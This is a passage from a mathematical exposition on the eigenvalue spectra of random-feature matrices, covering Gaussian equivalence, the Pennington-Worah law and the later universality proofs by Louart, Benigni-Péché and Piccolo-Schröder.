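κ′(0) XᵀX/n₀ + (κ(1) − κ(0) − κ′(0)) I + (κ(0) + κ″(0)/(2n₀)) J

by a matrix whose largest singular value tends to zero in probability. Here J is the matrix of ones. (The full theorem also allows correlated coordinates.) The identity term corrects the diagonal, where the true entry is about κ(1) and the linear formula gives κ(0) + κ′(0). The J term has rank one, so it affects single eigenvalues and leaves the bulk alone. For the kernel κ(x) = eˣ, for instance, the bulk is the spectrum of XᵀX/n₀ moved to the right by e − 2 ≈ 0.72. All the nonlinearity of the exponential has gone into a constant shift.

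The hard part of the proof is the quadratic term of the expansion. Each of its entries is of order 1/n₀, but there are m² of them, and the sum of their squares does not vanish. Their common mean is included in J. El Karoui showed that the expected trace of the fourth power of the remaining matrix tends to zero, so its largest singular value does too. Roughly speaking, the m entries of a row have irregular signs and add up to about √m/n₀ instead of m/n₀. The cubic entries are of order n₀^(−3/2), which is small enough to make them negligible even if all their signs agreed.

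In random features the nonlinearity gets larger inputs. The entries of WX/√n₀ are of order one, so f acts over the whole range of a Gaussian variable, and its slope at zero has no special role. Cheng and Singer (2012), in *The Spectrum of Random Inner-product Kernel Matrices*, treated kernel matrices with this scaling. Their matrix has zeros on the diagonal and the entries f(x·x′/√n₀)/√n₀ elsewhere, with standard Gaussian points. The function f is centred and need not be continuous; it must have a finite variance and a Hermite-type expansion that converges uniformly in n₀. With n₀/m → φ, the histogram of eigenvalues converges almost surely, and the transform g of the limit solves

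−1/g = z + a₁(1 − 1/(1 + a₁g/φ)) + (θ₁ − θ₂)g/φ.

Without the last term, the equation is the Marchenko-Pastur equation for the linear kernel a₁x, shifted because the diagonal is empty. If a₁ = 0, the full equation becomes −1/g = z + θ₁g/φ, which is the equation of the semicircle law, the limiting spectral distribution of a symmetric matrix with independent entries. In general, adding an independent symmetric noise matrix to a matrix with transform g₀ gives a matrix whose transform g satisfies g(z) = g₀(z + sg(z)), where s is the variance of the noise spectrum. The last term has this effect, with s = (θ₁ − θ₂)/φ. The kernel matrix therefore has the spectrum of a linear kernel matrix plus noise.

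Cheng and Singer also found that each Hermite term of degree two or more has a semicircle as its limiting spectrum, and so does any sum of these terms. The squared radii add, as they do for independent noise matrices. In their simulations, the formula fitted the sign function, for which θ₂/θ₁ = 2/π ≈ 0.64, and even |x|^(−1/4), which is infinite at zero.

The earlier theorem is a limiting case of this one. In the second scaling, a smooth kernel becomes √n₀·κ(x/√n₀), which approaches a straight line as n₀ grows, so θ₁ and θ₂ coincide and no noise remains. The noise persists when a nonlinear function keeps its shape as n₀ grows.

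At the end of their paper, Cheng and Singer proposed an extension to rectangular matrices with entries f(x·y), where x and y come from two independent sets of vectors, and conjectured that the singular values have a limit. The random feature matrix has this form, with the rows of W as one set and the columns of X as the other. Pennington and Worah found the limit for the Gaussian case five years later.

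### The Gaussian equivalent

Split the centred function f into its linear Hermite term and everything else:

f(x) = a₁x + r(x), with r = a₂h₂ + a₃h₃ + …

The first term is the projection of f onto the linear functions, and the remainder r(ξ) is uncorrelated with ξ and has variance θ₁ − θ₂. Kanazawa compares this single-variable decomposition to the Bussgang decomposition in signal processing, which dates from 1952.

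The step from one variable to a matrix is much bolder. It keeps the linear part as it is and replaces the whole matrix r(WX/√n₀) by independent Gaussian entries of the same variance. The result is the Gaussian equivalent

√θ₂ WX/√n₀ + √(θ₁ − θ₂) Z,

where Z has independent standard Gaussian entries and is independent of W and X. (The sign of a₁ plays no role, because W and −W have the same distribution.) For the centred ReLU this is 0.5·WX/√n₀ + 0.30·Z, and for the centred absolute value it is 0.60·Z.

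Péché showed in 2019 that the covariance matrix of this sum has the Pennington-Worah law as its limiting spectral distribution. A matrix of the form "fixed signal plus independent noise" is called an information-plus-noise matrix. A theory of its spectrum already existed, and it gives properties of the limit that are hard to read off a quartic equation. Dozier and Silverstein (2004), in *Analysis of the Limiting Spectral Distribution of Large Dimensional Information-Plus-Noise Type Matrices*, proved that away from zero the limit has a continuous density, which is analytic wherever it is positive. In the most relevant cases, the density falls to zero at an edge like the square root of the distance to that edge.

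The closed walks of the 2017 proof show that the Gaussian equivalent has the same second moment as f(WX/√n₀). Every entry of the equivalent has variance θ₂ + (θ₁ − θ₂) = θ₁, so walks in which the two rows or the two columns coincide contribute the same amount in both models. If the rows and columns are distinct, the walk is a rectangle, and any product that contains an entry of Z has mean zero. This leaves the product of four linear entries, whose mean is θ₂²/n₀, as in the nonlinear model.

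The higher moments agree for the same reason. In either model, a double edge has the factor θ₁, and a longer cycle has the factor that comes from the linear part alone. Every tree of cycles thus has the same weight in both, and equal moments mean equal limiting distributions. (The same check catches a slip in *A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices*, which restates the theorem with the noise divided by √n₀ instead of √m. The first moment would then be wrong unless n₀ = m.)

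The sum also explains how nonlinearity changes the bottom of the spectrum. In the example with 500 inputs, 1,000 features and 4,000 data points, half of the eigenvalues of M are zero when f is linear. When f is nonlinear, the noise matrix has full rank and makes these eigenvalues positive. For the ReLU, scaled to θ₁ = 1, the lower edge of the bulk is at about 0.09, even though only 27 per cent of the variance is nonlinear.

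### The same answer with the data held fixed

The approach of Louart and colleagues, who held X fixed, also leads to the Gaussian equivalent, without any counting of graphs. It rests on the covariance matrix Φ that the independent rows of Y share. From here on the letter K replaces Φ, to keep the matrix apart from the ratio φ:

K(x, x′) = the mean of f(w·x/√n₀) f(w·x′/√n₀) over a random row w of W.

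Because the rows of Y are independent, we can reuse the argument behind the Marchenko-Pastur law. Let R′ be the resolvent of the Gram matrix with one row y of Y removed. Since y is independent of R′, yᵀR′y/m should be close to its mean, tr(KR′)/m. The only change from the original argument is the matrix K inside the trace.

However, a known covariance does not guarantee that such quadratic forms stay close to their means. *Anisotropic Local Law for Non-Separable Sample Covariance Matrices* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which a standard Gaussian vector is multiplied by an independent bounded random number whose mean square is one. The product has identity covariance, but every quadratic form fluctuates with the random number, and the Marchenko-Pastur law can fail. The central step of the 2017 proof is therefore a lemma that bounds the probability that yᵀAy/m, for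 a fixed matrix A of norm at most one, deviates from its mean by more than t. The bound is a constant times exp(−c′n₁·min(t, t²)), where c′ is a positive constant.

The lemma needs three assumptions:

- f is Lipschitz, meaning that its slopes are bounded;
- each weight is a Lipschitz function of its own independent Gaussian variable;
- the largest singular value of X/√n₀ stays bounded as the sizes grow in proportion.

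The first assumption allows the ReLU, the absolute value and the sigmoid, but excludes the sign function and x². The second allows uniformly distributed weights, but excludes weights that take only the values 1 and −1. The theorem does not assume a distribution for the data.

Under these assumptions, the difference between the histogram of eigenvalues and an explicit distribution tends to zero with probability one. With c = n₁/m, u = 1 + zg and v = 1 − cu, as in the quartic, the equation for this distribution is

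v = (1/m) tr (I + cgK)⁻¹.

An ordinary sample covariance matrix with population covariance K obeys the same equation, so all of f is now inside K.

### Expanding the conditional covariance

For Gaussian weights and two fixed data points, w·x/√n₀ and w·x′/√n₀ are jointly Gaussian, with variances close to one and correlation ρ = x·x′/n₀. Hermite polynomials handle such pairs neatly: the mean of hⱼ(ξ)hₖ(ξ′) is ρᵏ if j = k and zero otherwise. Hence, for a centred f,

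K(x, x′) = θ₂ρ + a₂²ρ² + a₃²ρ³ + …

The series adds up to θ₁ on the diagonal, where ρ = 1. Off the diagonal, ρ is about 1/√n₀, so the terms after the first are much smaller.

Louart and colleagues worked out K in closed form for several functions. The next table lists its entries for data points with |x|² = n₀ and Gaussian weights. Some of these functions are not centred, so their rows include a constant a₀², which centring removes.

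| f | Entry of K at correlation ρ | For small ρ | θ₂ | θ₁ − θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (ρ arccos(−ρ) + √(1 − ρ²))/(2π) | 1/(2π) + ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) | 0.250 | 0.091 |
| Absolute value | 2(ρ arcsin ρ + √(1 − ρ²))/π | 2/π + ρ²/π | 0 | 0.363 |
| Sign | 2 arcsin(ρ)/π | 2ρ/π + ρ³/(3π) | 0.637 | 0.363 |
| Error function | 2 arcsin(2ρ/3)/π | 4ρ/(3π) + 8ρ³/(81π) | 0.424 | 0.040 |
| Sine | e⁻¹ sinh ρ | e⁻¹(ρ + ρ³/6) | 0.368 | 0.064 |
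| Cosine | e⁻¹ cosh ρ | e⁻¹(1 + ρ²/2) | 0 | 0.200 |

In each formula, θ₂ is the slope at ρ = 0, and θ₁ − θ₂ is the value at ρ = 1 minus the constant and linear terms. The K for the ReLU is the sum of those for x/2 and |x|/2, because an odd and an even function of symmetric inputs are uncorrelated.

K is itself a kernel matrix of the type El Karoui studied, with the power series above as κ. Since κ(0) = 0, κ′(0) = θ₂ and κ(1) = θ₁, his approximation gives

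K ≈ θ₂XᵀX/n₀ + (θ₁ − θ₂)I

for data with independent coordinates and a smooth enough series. What remains is a multiple of J with coefficient a₂²/n₀, which can move single eigenvalues but not the bulk. (The lengths of the data points also vary slightly, by a relative amount of order 1/√n₀. This adds another term of low rank and errors that vanish.)

The right-hand side is exactly the covariance of one row of the Gaussian equivalent when X is fixed. The linear part contributes θ₂XᵀX/n₀, and the independent noise contributes a multiple of the identity. Because the sample-covariance equation depends only on K, both models have the same spectrum.

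With 500 inputs and 4,000 data points, XᵀX/n₀ has 500 nonzero eigenvalues. For the ReLU, again scaled to θ₁ = 1, K therefore has 3,500 eigenvalues near 0.27 and 500 between about 2.7 and 11. The nonlinearity adds about 0.27 to all 4,000 eigenvalues, and the linear part of the data's contribution raises 500 of them further.

Inserting this K into the equation for v also recovers the quartic. The eigenvalues of XᵀX/n₀ follow the Marchenko-Pastur law with shape parameter 1/φ, whose transform g_X(ζ) satisfies

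ζg_X²/φ + (ζ + 1/φ − 1)g_X + 1 = 0.

The trace in the formula for v is an average of this kind, and comparing the two gives

g_X = cθ₂gv at the point ζ = −(1 + c(θ₁ − θ₂)g)/(cθ₂g).

If we substitute both into the quadratic, use 1 − v = cu and c/φ = 1/ψ, and divide by c, we get the same equation that Pennington and Worah derived from trees of cycles. The quartic therefore comes from applying the Marchenko-Pastur argument twice, first to the random data and then to the random weights.

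### A test on images

Louart and colleagues checked their formulas on the MNIST handwritten digits. They had proved the formula for the training error but only conjectured the one for the test error. They took 784-pixel images of sevens and nines, centred and rescaled them, passed them through 512 random neurons, and used ridge regression to tell the two digits apart. For three Lipschitz activation functions, the training and test errors, averaged over 100 draws of W, lay on the theoretical curves across the whole range of the ridge penalty. The fit was slightly looser for discontinuous and other non-Lipschitz functions, for which they had no theorem. Evaluating the formulas took 100 to 500 times less computing time than simulating the networks.

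Images of digits are far from Gaussian, so the match is good evidence that the sample-covariance step holds for real data. It is not evidence for the linear approximation of K, because the theoretical curves used the exact K, computed from the images. Correlations between real images may also be far from 1/√n₀.

### Noise made from W and X

W and X completely determine the remainder r(WX/√n₀). For the absolute value, each of its entries is |x| − √(2/π), where x is the corresponding entry of WX/√n₀, so a scatter plot of one against the other would show a V. It seems odd that independent noise could replace such a matrix.

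Eigenvalues, however, depend on products of entries around closed walks, and the shortest walk on which dependence between entries can have an effect is the rectangle. For the matrix with entries hₖ(WX/√n₀), the two rows of the rectangle are independent when X is fixed, and each contributes a factor ρᵏ. The mean of the product is therefore the average of ρ²ᵏ, which is about 1/n₀ for k = 1, 3/n₀² for k = 2 and 15/n₀³ for k = 3. Summed over all rectangles, the contribution to the second moment is about n₁/n₀ for the linear term and 3n₁/n₀² for the quadratic term. With 500 inputs and 1,000 features, these are 2 and 0.012. Cheng and Singer found the same drop in kernel matrices, where the product around four distinct points is smaller by at least one more factor of n₀ for degree two and above.

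Their treatment of data on a sphere suggests a geometric reason. On the sphere, the polynomial that replaces hₖ(w·x/√n₀) can be written as an inner product of two longer vectors, one computed from w alone and the other from x alone. These vectors have about n₀ᵏ/k! coordinates, or exactly 125,249 for n₀ = 500 and k = 2. The matrix of k-th terms is therefore a product of two matrices, like WX, but with this larger inner dimension instead of n₀.

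The entries of a product of two random matrices look more like independent noise as the inner dimension grows. For a linear f, this is already in the Pennington-Worah law, where the effect of the dependence between entries is proportional to n₁/n₀. The quadratic term behaves like a linear layer with 125,249 inputs, so a matrix of 1,000 features and 4,000 data points is far too small to show the layer's structure. It would become visible if the number of features or data points grew like n₀², and Fan and colleagues mention that Gaussian equivalence is known to fail in that regime.

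*A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices* explains, for odd polynomials, why the noise should be independent of the linear part even though both come from the same W and X. It groups terms by which inner indices coincide. Take f(x) = x³. An entry of Y is then a triple sum over inner indices l₁, l₂ and l₃, divided by n₀^(3/2). When two of the indices coincide, they contribute the sum over l of W(i,l)²X(l,μ)², which is close to n₀ for every i and μ. The remaining factor gives an entry of the linear matrix, and since there are three ways to choose the pair, these terms add up to 3 times that matrix. The terms with three different indices are uncorrelated with the linear matrix, and their sum has variance 6. So θ₂ = 9 and θ₁ − θ₂ = 6, which matches the Hermite coefficients of x³. The terms in which all three indices coincide are too small to affect the bulk.

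In a polynomial of higher degree, the number of indices left after pairing can be 1, 3, 5 and so on. The paper proves that the corresponding matrices converge jointly to a linear matrix and a sequence of Gaussian noise matrices, all independent of one another. They converge in traffic distribution, which covers the moments of the matrices and a wider family of sums indexed by graphs. The proof requires entries with mean zero, variance one and finite moments of every order, but they need not be Gaussian.

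When two activation functions are applied to the same W and X, their noise matrices can be correlated. If the functions have Hermite coefficients aₖ and bₖ, the covariance of their corresponding noise entries is a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …. The noise is perfectly correlated for the ReLU and the absolute value, because the ReLU's remainder after the constant and linear terms is exactly half that of the absolute value.

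### What "Gaussian equivalence" can mean

Kanazawa warns that "Gaussian equivalence" refers to different statements in the literature. The weakest is that two matrices have the same limiting spectral distribution. Péché proved this form, and Kanazawa proves an analogue of it for complex numbers. Here the Gaussian equivalent can use a new W and X, drawn independently of the originals, because the spectral distribution contains no information about eigenvectors. For the same reason, this form doesn't determine how a particular data set or target lies relative to the eigenvectors.

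A stronger statement compares resolvents, which depend on eigenvectors as well as eigenvalues, so the Gaussian equivalent must contain the same X as the nonlinear model. With X fixed, Louart and colleagues proved that the mean of (YᵀY/m + γI)⁻¹ differs from a deterministic matrix built from K by at most about n₁^(−1/2) in operator norm. In 2026, Fan and colleagues sharpened this to a result for a single random matrix instead of an average. For any two fixed unit vectors a and b, they approximate aᵀ(S − zI)⁻¹b, where S is the sample covariance matrix of the features, by a deterministic limit that depends only on the features' mean and covariance. The approximation holds for z almost as close to the real axis as the typical gap between neighbouring eigenvalues. They describe their theorem as a strong form of Gaussian equivalence.

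The third use of the phrase concerns learning: a regression on the nonlinear features and one on their Gaussian equivalent have the same training and test error in the limit. For ridge regression the training error is

(γ²/m) yᵀ(YᵀY/m + γI)⁻²y,

so it depends on how the target vector y lines up with the eigenvectors. The test error also involves new data points, which do not appear in the resolvent of the training features at all. Equality of errors therefore needs theorems of its own, with assumptions about the target.

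An example from Louart and colleagues shows how much the first and third meanings can differ. They drew data points from two classes with the same mean. In one class the first half of the coordinates had variance 1 and the second half variance 4, up to a common scale, and in the other class the variances were swapped. The activation function was 1 − t²/2, the targets were 1 and −1, and they compared three distributions for the weights, all with mean zero and variance one. Always predicting zero gives a test error of 1. The error fell below that with Gaussian weights but never with weights of ±1, and it was lowest with weights from a heavier-tailed Student distribution.

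The reason is a single term in K. Its average is proportional to (m₄ − 1)/n₀, where m₄ is the fourth moment of a weight, and this average is about twice as large for two points of the same class as for two points of different classes. m₄ − 1 is 2 for Gaussian weights and 4 for the Student weights, but it is zero for weights of ±1, so the classes can't be told apart from K. The term has low rank, so the bulk of the spectrum is the same for all three distributions. With Gaussian weights, K also has one isolated eigenvalue whose eigenvector separates the classes, which is missing with ±1 weights.

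## 2019 to 2021: proofs for sub-Gaussian weights and data

In that example the bulk of the spectrum did not depend on the distribution of the weights. Benigni and Péché proved a general result of this kind in 2019 for data with independent entries. They showed that the Pennington-Worah law holds for many distributions of W and X, and that only the mean and variance of the entries matter. Random matrix theorists call this property universality.

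It matters in practice for uniform initial weights and for weights of ±1. Weights of ±1 need only one bit of memory each, and the theorem of Louart and colleagues does not cover them.

Universality is not obvious for such discrete entries. If W and X contain only 1 and −1 and there are 500 inputs, each entry of WX/√n₀ is a sum of 500 signs divided by √500. Its possible values are spaced 0.09 apart, so the values of f between these points do not affect Y. The limiting spectrum still depends on f through θ₁ and θ₂, which are averages over a continuous Gaussian variable.

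### The theorem

Let W and X be independent of each other. Within each matrix, let the entries be independent and identically distributed, with mean zero and variance one. Their tails must satisfy

P(|W(i,l)| > t) ≤ exp(−ϑt^α), and likewise for X,

for some ϑ > 0 and some α > 1. Gaussian entries have α = 2. For α between 1 and 2 the tails can be heavier than Gaussian, although Benigni and Péché still call them sub-Gaussian. (As printed, the bound applies to every t > 0, and entries of ±1 violate it for t below 1. A constant in front of the exponential repairs this, and the proof uses only the resulting bounds on the moments.)

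The function f must have mean zero under the Gaussian and be infinitely differentiable, with constants C, c and A₀ such that its n-th derivative satisfies

|f⁽ⁿ⁾(x)| ≤ C·A^(cn) for all |x| ≤ A,

for every n ≥ 1 and every A ≥ A₀. In the proportional limit, the histogram of the eigenvalues of M then converges weakly to the Pennington-Worah law, almost surely. Weak convergence means that the average of any bounded continuous function over the eigenvalues converges. "Almost surely" means that this happens with probability one along a single sequence of growing random matrices, whereas the 2017 proof found only the limits of the expected moments.

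### Fourth moments in the linear case

The function f(x) = x shows how the distribution of the entries can drop out. Let w₄ be the fourth moment of a weight, which is 3 for Gaussian weights, 1.8 for uniform ones and 1 for weights of ±1. For one row i and two different columns μ and ν, the mean of Y(i,μ)²Y(i,ν)² is exactly

1 + (w₄ − 1)/n₀.

The product around a rectangle has mean exactly 1/n₀ for every distribution, because each entry of W and X in it occurs twice. The fourth moment of the entries therefore affects the second moment of the spectrum only at order 1/n₀. With 500 inputs, 1,000 features and 4,000 data points, the expected second moment is about 3.25 for Gaussian entries, and changing the weights to ±1 lowers it by about 0.004.

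When f is nonlinear, higher powers of the entries appear in many more terms. The proof mainly has to show that each of these terms is smaller by at least a factor of n₀.

### Odd powers

Benigni and Péché begin with f(x) = xᵏ for odd k, apart from a constant factor, and with bounded entries. Each entry of Y is then a sum over k inner indices:

Y(i,μ) = n₀^(−k/2) Σ W(i,l₁)X(l₁,μ) ⋯ W(i,lₖ)X(lₖ,μ).

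Each step of the closed walks from the 2017 proof now has k inner indices, and the paper calls the step together with these indices a niche. The entries of W and X are independent with mean zero, so a product of them has mean zero unless every entry in it occurs at least twice. Each inner index that remains free has about n₀ possible values, so the terms with the most free inner indices are the largest.

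For the cube, a rectangle has four niches with three inner indices each. Two equal indices l in the niche (i,μ) give W(i,l)²X(l,μ)², which meets the condition by itself. The third index has no partner in the niche. If its value is l, then W(i,l) must occur again in the neighbouring niche (i,ν), where it is multiplied by X(l,ν). That entry must occur again in the next niche, and so on around the rectangle, so the four unpaired indices are all equal.

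This leaves five free inner indices, the shared one and one for the pair in each of the four niches. The four factors n₀^(−3/2) multiply to n₀⁻⁶, so the mean is of order n₀⁵/n₀⁶ = 1/n₀. Each niche has three choices for its unpaired index, which gives a factor of 3⁴ = 81. Since θ₂ = 9 for the cube, the mean is θ₂²/n₀, the same as for Gaussian entries.

The same count works for any odd k. A cycle of 2q niches with q > 1 has 1 + q(k − 1) free inner indices and a prefactor of n₀^(−qk), which together give n₀^(1−q). Each niche has k choices for the unpaired index, and the number of ways to pair the other k − 1 is the mean of ξ^(k−1). Each niche therefore contributes the mean of kξ^(k−1), which is the mean of f′(ξ), and the whole cycle contributes θ₂^q n₀^(1−q).

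In a double edge, both niches have the same row and the same column, so any two of their 2k indices can form a pair. The number of ways to pair all 2k indices equals the mean of ξ²ᵏ, which is θ₁, so θ₁ = 15 for the cube (k = 3).

### Why higher moments do not matter

The fourth moments of the entries appear only when more inner indices coincide than necessary. The next table lists the possibilities for the cube on a rectangle.

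| Matching of the inner indices | Free indices | Fourth moments that appear | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared index and a separate pair in each niche | 5 | none | 1 |
| The pair in one niche equals the shared index | 4 | of W and X | 1/n₀ |
| The pairs in two neighbouring niches are equal | 4 | of W or X | 1/n₀ |
| The pairs in two opposite niches are equal | 4 | none | 1/n₀ |
| No pairs, but three separate indices that each run around the rectangle | 3 | none | 1/n₀² |

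For larger k, several pairs in the same niche can also coincide, which brings in the fourth and higher moments of both matrices. Each coincidence removes a free index, and therefore a factor of n₀. The number of coincidences grows with k, but Benigni and Péché show that their total relative contribution is at most a constant times k³/n₀.

For a tree of cycles, the same count applies to each cycle, since matchings between different cycles also reduce the contribution by a factor of n₀. The remaining graphs are negligible, as in the Gaussian case. For walks of 2q steps, their relative contribution is at most of order q⁵(1 + q²ᵏ)/n₀ in the version Benigni and Péché published in the *Electronic Journal of Probability* in 2021. (The preprint has q³ instead of q⁵.) The bound tends to zero for every fixed q, even if k grows slowly with the matrix size.

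### Even powers and general polynomials

An even power must be centred. For f(x) = x² − 1, subtracting 1 cancels the average of the terms in which the two inner indices of a niche pair with each other, so every niche must share an index with a neighbour.

For even powers, a single index cannot run around the cycle as it does for odd powers, because it would leave an odd number of indices in each niche, and these cannot all form pairs. In long cycles, the largest contribution comes from keeping the pairs inside the niches and making the pairs of two neighbouring niches equal. If the neighbours share a row, this produces the fourth power of a weight. There is one fewer free index than for an odd power, and the whole cycle contributes order 1/n₁ to any moment of the spectrum.

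A single eigenvalue of order one contributes exactly this much to a moment. The calculation therefore agrees with the example of Louart and colleagues, where f was also even and the fourth moment of the weights affected only an isolated eigenvalue.

Even powers therefore have no effect in cycles longer than 2, which agrees with θ₂ = 0, but they do contribute in a double edge. For x² − 1, there are three ways to pair the four points. The pairing that matches points within each niche cancels, and the other two give θ₁ = 2.

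For a general polynomial, each niche can have a different power. In a cycle longer than 2, every niche with an even power reduces the contribution by a factor of √n₀, so only odd powers contribute in the limit. Summing their contributions in one niche gives the mean of f′(ξ) for the whole polynomial, and the cycle again contributes a factor of θ₂^q n₀^(1−q). The moments therefore equal those of the Gaussian case.

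### From expected moments to a single matrix

Benigni and Péché bound the variance of the moments to show that the moments of one random matrix stay close to their expectations. The variance involves pairs of closed walks, and a pair contributes only if the two walks share an entry of W or X. Walks that share W(i,l) have both the row i and the inner index l in common, and each shared index removes a factor of n. Walks that instead have two rows or columns in common also lose two factors of n. The variance is therefore of order 1/n₁², which is summable over n₁, so the moments converge almost surely by the Borel-Cantelli lemma.

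The fluctuations are already small for matrices of moderate size. With f(x) = x, Gaussian entries and the same 500 inputs, 1,000 features and 4,000 data points, the average eigenvalue of M has mean 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.0023.

A short argument extends the proof from bounded entries to entries with the tails in the theorem. The k-th moment of such an entry is at most Cᵏk^(k/α), so k^(1/α) can replace the bound A on the entries in all error terms. These terms still vanish because k is much smaller than any power of n₁.

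### From polynomials to other functions

For a general f, the proof compares Y with the matrix that results from a Taylor polynomial of f at zero. The entries of WX/√n₀ are rarely large. With probability tending to one, all of them lie between −A and A, where A = (log n₁)^(1/2+δ) for a small δ > 0. On this interval, and apart from a constant that changes Y only by a matrix of rank one, the error of the polynomial of degree about k is at most

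C·A^((1+c)k)/k!.

Dividing both matrices by √m and measuring their difference by its largest singular value multiplies this error by about √m. Benigni and Péché choose k = c₀ log n₁/log log n₁. Then k! is roughly n₁^c₀, and the power of A is n₁^(c₀(1+c)(1/2+δ)). If c is below 1, a large enough c₀ makes the bound tend to zero. The polynomial's degree k must therefore grow with the matrix, so the error terms for polynomials have to allow for this.

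The ratio log n₁/log log n₁ grows very slowly, from about 3.6 for a thousand features to 5.3 for a million. These bounds prove the limit but give little information about the error at practical sizes.

### Which functions satisfy the derivative bound

With A fixed at A₀, the derivative bound on f limits the n-th derivative at zero to C·Bⁿ, where B = A₀ᶜ. The Taylor series divides this derivative by n!, so it converges for every real and complex x. The bound therefore restricts f to functions with this property, called entire functions, and also forces f to grow no faster than an exponential in the complex plane.

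The hyperbolic tangent is not entire. Its odd derivatives at zero are 1, −2, 16, −272, 7936, …, which grow in magnitude faster than any Bⁿ. Its Taylor series at zero diverges for |x| > π/2 ≈ 1.57, where about 12 per cent of standard Gaussian inputs fall. The series for the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and the softplus function log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of the ReLU, also diverge for |x| > π.

Yet Benigni and Péché list exactly these three functions as examples that the theorem covers. Taken literally, the bound and the list are incompatible, but their journal version keeps both. The Taylor argument in the preprint does not work for these functions, and it also needs c < 1, a condition the theorem does not state.

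Sines, cosines and finite sums of them satisfy the bound, and a separate theorem covers polynomials. Not every entire function satisfies the bound; for example, the even-order derivatives of exp(−2x²) at zero begin 1, −4, 48, −960 and 26,880, which again grow too fast. Of the four functions with zero mean derivative that Pennington and Worah plotted, only the wave-like one satisfies the bound.

The condition on f seems to have become stricter over time. In the abstract of an April 2019 talk, *Eigenvalue distribution for non linear models of random matrices*, Péché assumed only that f is smooth. In the later preprint, Benigni and Péché assume that f is real analytic, and they thank Dominik Schröder and Zhou Fan for pointing out errors in an earlier version. In the journal version, they concede that this class of functions is restrictive, but explain that strong regularity of f lets them assume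 less about the random entries, because the proof does not need strong concentration bounds. Louart and colleagues instead assumed less about f and more about the weights.

The ReLU has a corner at zero, so the theorem does not cover it, although the paper plots the eigenvalues for the ReLU next to those for tanh.

### A proof with cumulants

For tanh, the sigmoid and softplus, a different proof fills the gap. Piccolo and Schröder assume that the entries of W and X are independent and centred with finite moments of every order, which is weaker than the tail bound above. The function f must be infinitely differentiable, with no bound relating its different derivatives. Since the entries of WX/√n₀ rarely exceed log n₀, they first replace f by a smooth function that vanishes beyond 2 log n₀. (They state no condition on the growth of f, but the constants in their estimates depend on its derivatives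 up to this cut-off, so a function with very fast-growing derivatives would need more care. All derivatives of the three functions here are bounded.)

The proof treats Y as a matrix with dependent entries and uses joint cumulants to describe their dependence. The joint cumulant of two variables is their covariance. For more variables, it measures the dependence that remains after accounting for dependence within smaller groups, and it is zero whenever the variables split into two independent groups. For four variables with mean zero, it is the mean of their product minus three products of covariances, one for each way to split the variables into two pairs.

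For the four entries of Y at the corners of a rectangle, the covariances are negligible, so the cumulant is close to the mean of the product, which is θ₂²/n₀. In general, Piccolo and Schröder find that

- the variance of an entry is approximately θ₁;
- the joint cumulant of 2k different entries around a cycle is approximately θ₂ᵏn₀^(1−k), for k > 1.

They call these cycle correlations. The relative errors are of order n₀^(−1/2). For non-Gaussian entries, the mean of Y(i,μ) can also differ from zero by order n₀^(−1/2), which affects at most one eigenvalue.

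To compute the cumulants, they write f as a Fourier integral and expand the exponentials in powers of the entries of WX/√n₀. The leading terms link one copy of each entry around the cycle and pair up the remaining copies. These are the matchings that Benigni and Péché found in the niches, but here they appear only in this step.

### From the cumulants to the quartic

With R = (M − zI)⁻¹, the identity MR = I + zR gives

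u = 1 + zg = (1/(n₁m)) Σ Y(i,μ)(YᵀR)(μ,i),

where the sum runs over all rows i and columns μ. The second factor depends on Y as well, so its average cannot simply be multiplied by that of the first. For Gaussian variables, integration by parts solves this kind of problem, and the cumulant expansion generalises it to any variables with finite moments. It replaces Y(i,μ) by a sum over groups of entries, and each group contributes its joint cumulant with Y(i,μ) times a derivative of the second factor.

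The variance term comes first. Differentiating (YᵀR)(μ,i) with respect to Y(i,μ) gives, to leading order,

R(i,i) · (1 − (YᵀRY/m)(μ,μ)).

The average of R(i,i) over the rows is g, and the average of the other factor over the columns is v = 1 − cu. The variance therefore contributes θ₁gv. If there were no other cumulants, we would have u = θ₁gv, which is the equation of the Marchenko-Pastur law.

The longer cycles add a series of corrections:

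u = θ₁gv − θ₂²(gv)²/ψ + θ₂³(gv)³/ψ² − …

From the second term on, this is a geometric series, and its sum gives the equation obtained in the 2017 proof by counting trees of cycles. Piccolo and Schröder shift the summation index instead of summing the series term by term. The shift turns the corrections into a multiple of the original expansion, which leads directly to the quartic.

Cycles of every length matter, as counting powers of n shows. A cycle of 2k entries has a factor of 1/n₁ from averaging over the rows and a factor of m⁻ᵏ from the normalisation and the derivatives. Its k rows and k columns can be chosen in n₁ᵏmᵏ ways, and its cumulant is of order n₀^(1−k). The product of these four factors is of order one for every k. If an index occurs three times, the term is smaller by a factor of about √m.

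The paper also states that a cumulant is exactly zero whenever one of its row or column indices occurs only once. This is not quite true for even functions. For f(x) = x² − 1, two entries in the same column of Y have covariance (x₄ − 1)/n₀, where x₄ is the fourth moment of a data entry. But these covariances change u only by order 1/n₀, so they do not affect the limit.

### Concentration without moments

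The expansion determines the mean of g. To show that g itself is close to its mean, Piccolo and Schröder hold W fixed and reveal the columns of X one at a time. Each new column changes YYᵀ by a matrix of rank one. By the Sherman-Morrison formula, this changes the trace of the resolvent by at most 1/Im z, however large the column is. The deviation of g from its mean is then a sum of m small steps, each with conditional mean zero, divided by n₁. A standard inequality for such sums bounds the mean fourth power of the deviation by a constant times

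1/(n₁²(Im z)⁴).

The same argument with X fixed handles the rows of W. It uses only the fact that the columns are independent given W and the rows are independent given X. It does not use the smoothness of f or the moments of the entries.

The theorem holds even if z approaches the real axis as the matrix grows, as long as Im z stays above n₁^(−1/4+ε) for some ε > 0. Since Im z is the width of the blur in the inversion formula, the equation describes the spectrum at scales down to about n₁^(−1/4), or 0.1 for 10,000 features. The typical gap between neighbouring eigenvalues is far smaller.

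### What each proof allows

| Proof | Entries of W and X | Activation function | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennington and Worah | Gaussian | All powers of f(ξ) have finite mean | Gaussian integrals and moments |
| Louart and colleagues | Weights are Lipschitz functions of Gaussians; data fixed | Lipschitz | Concentration of quadratic forms |
| Benigni and Péché | Independent, tails exp(−ϑt^α) with α > 1 | Polynomials, or functions with the derivative bound | Moments |
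| Piccolo and Schröder | Independent, all moments finite | Infinitely differentiable | Cumulants and the resolvent |

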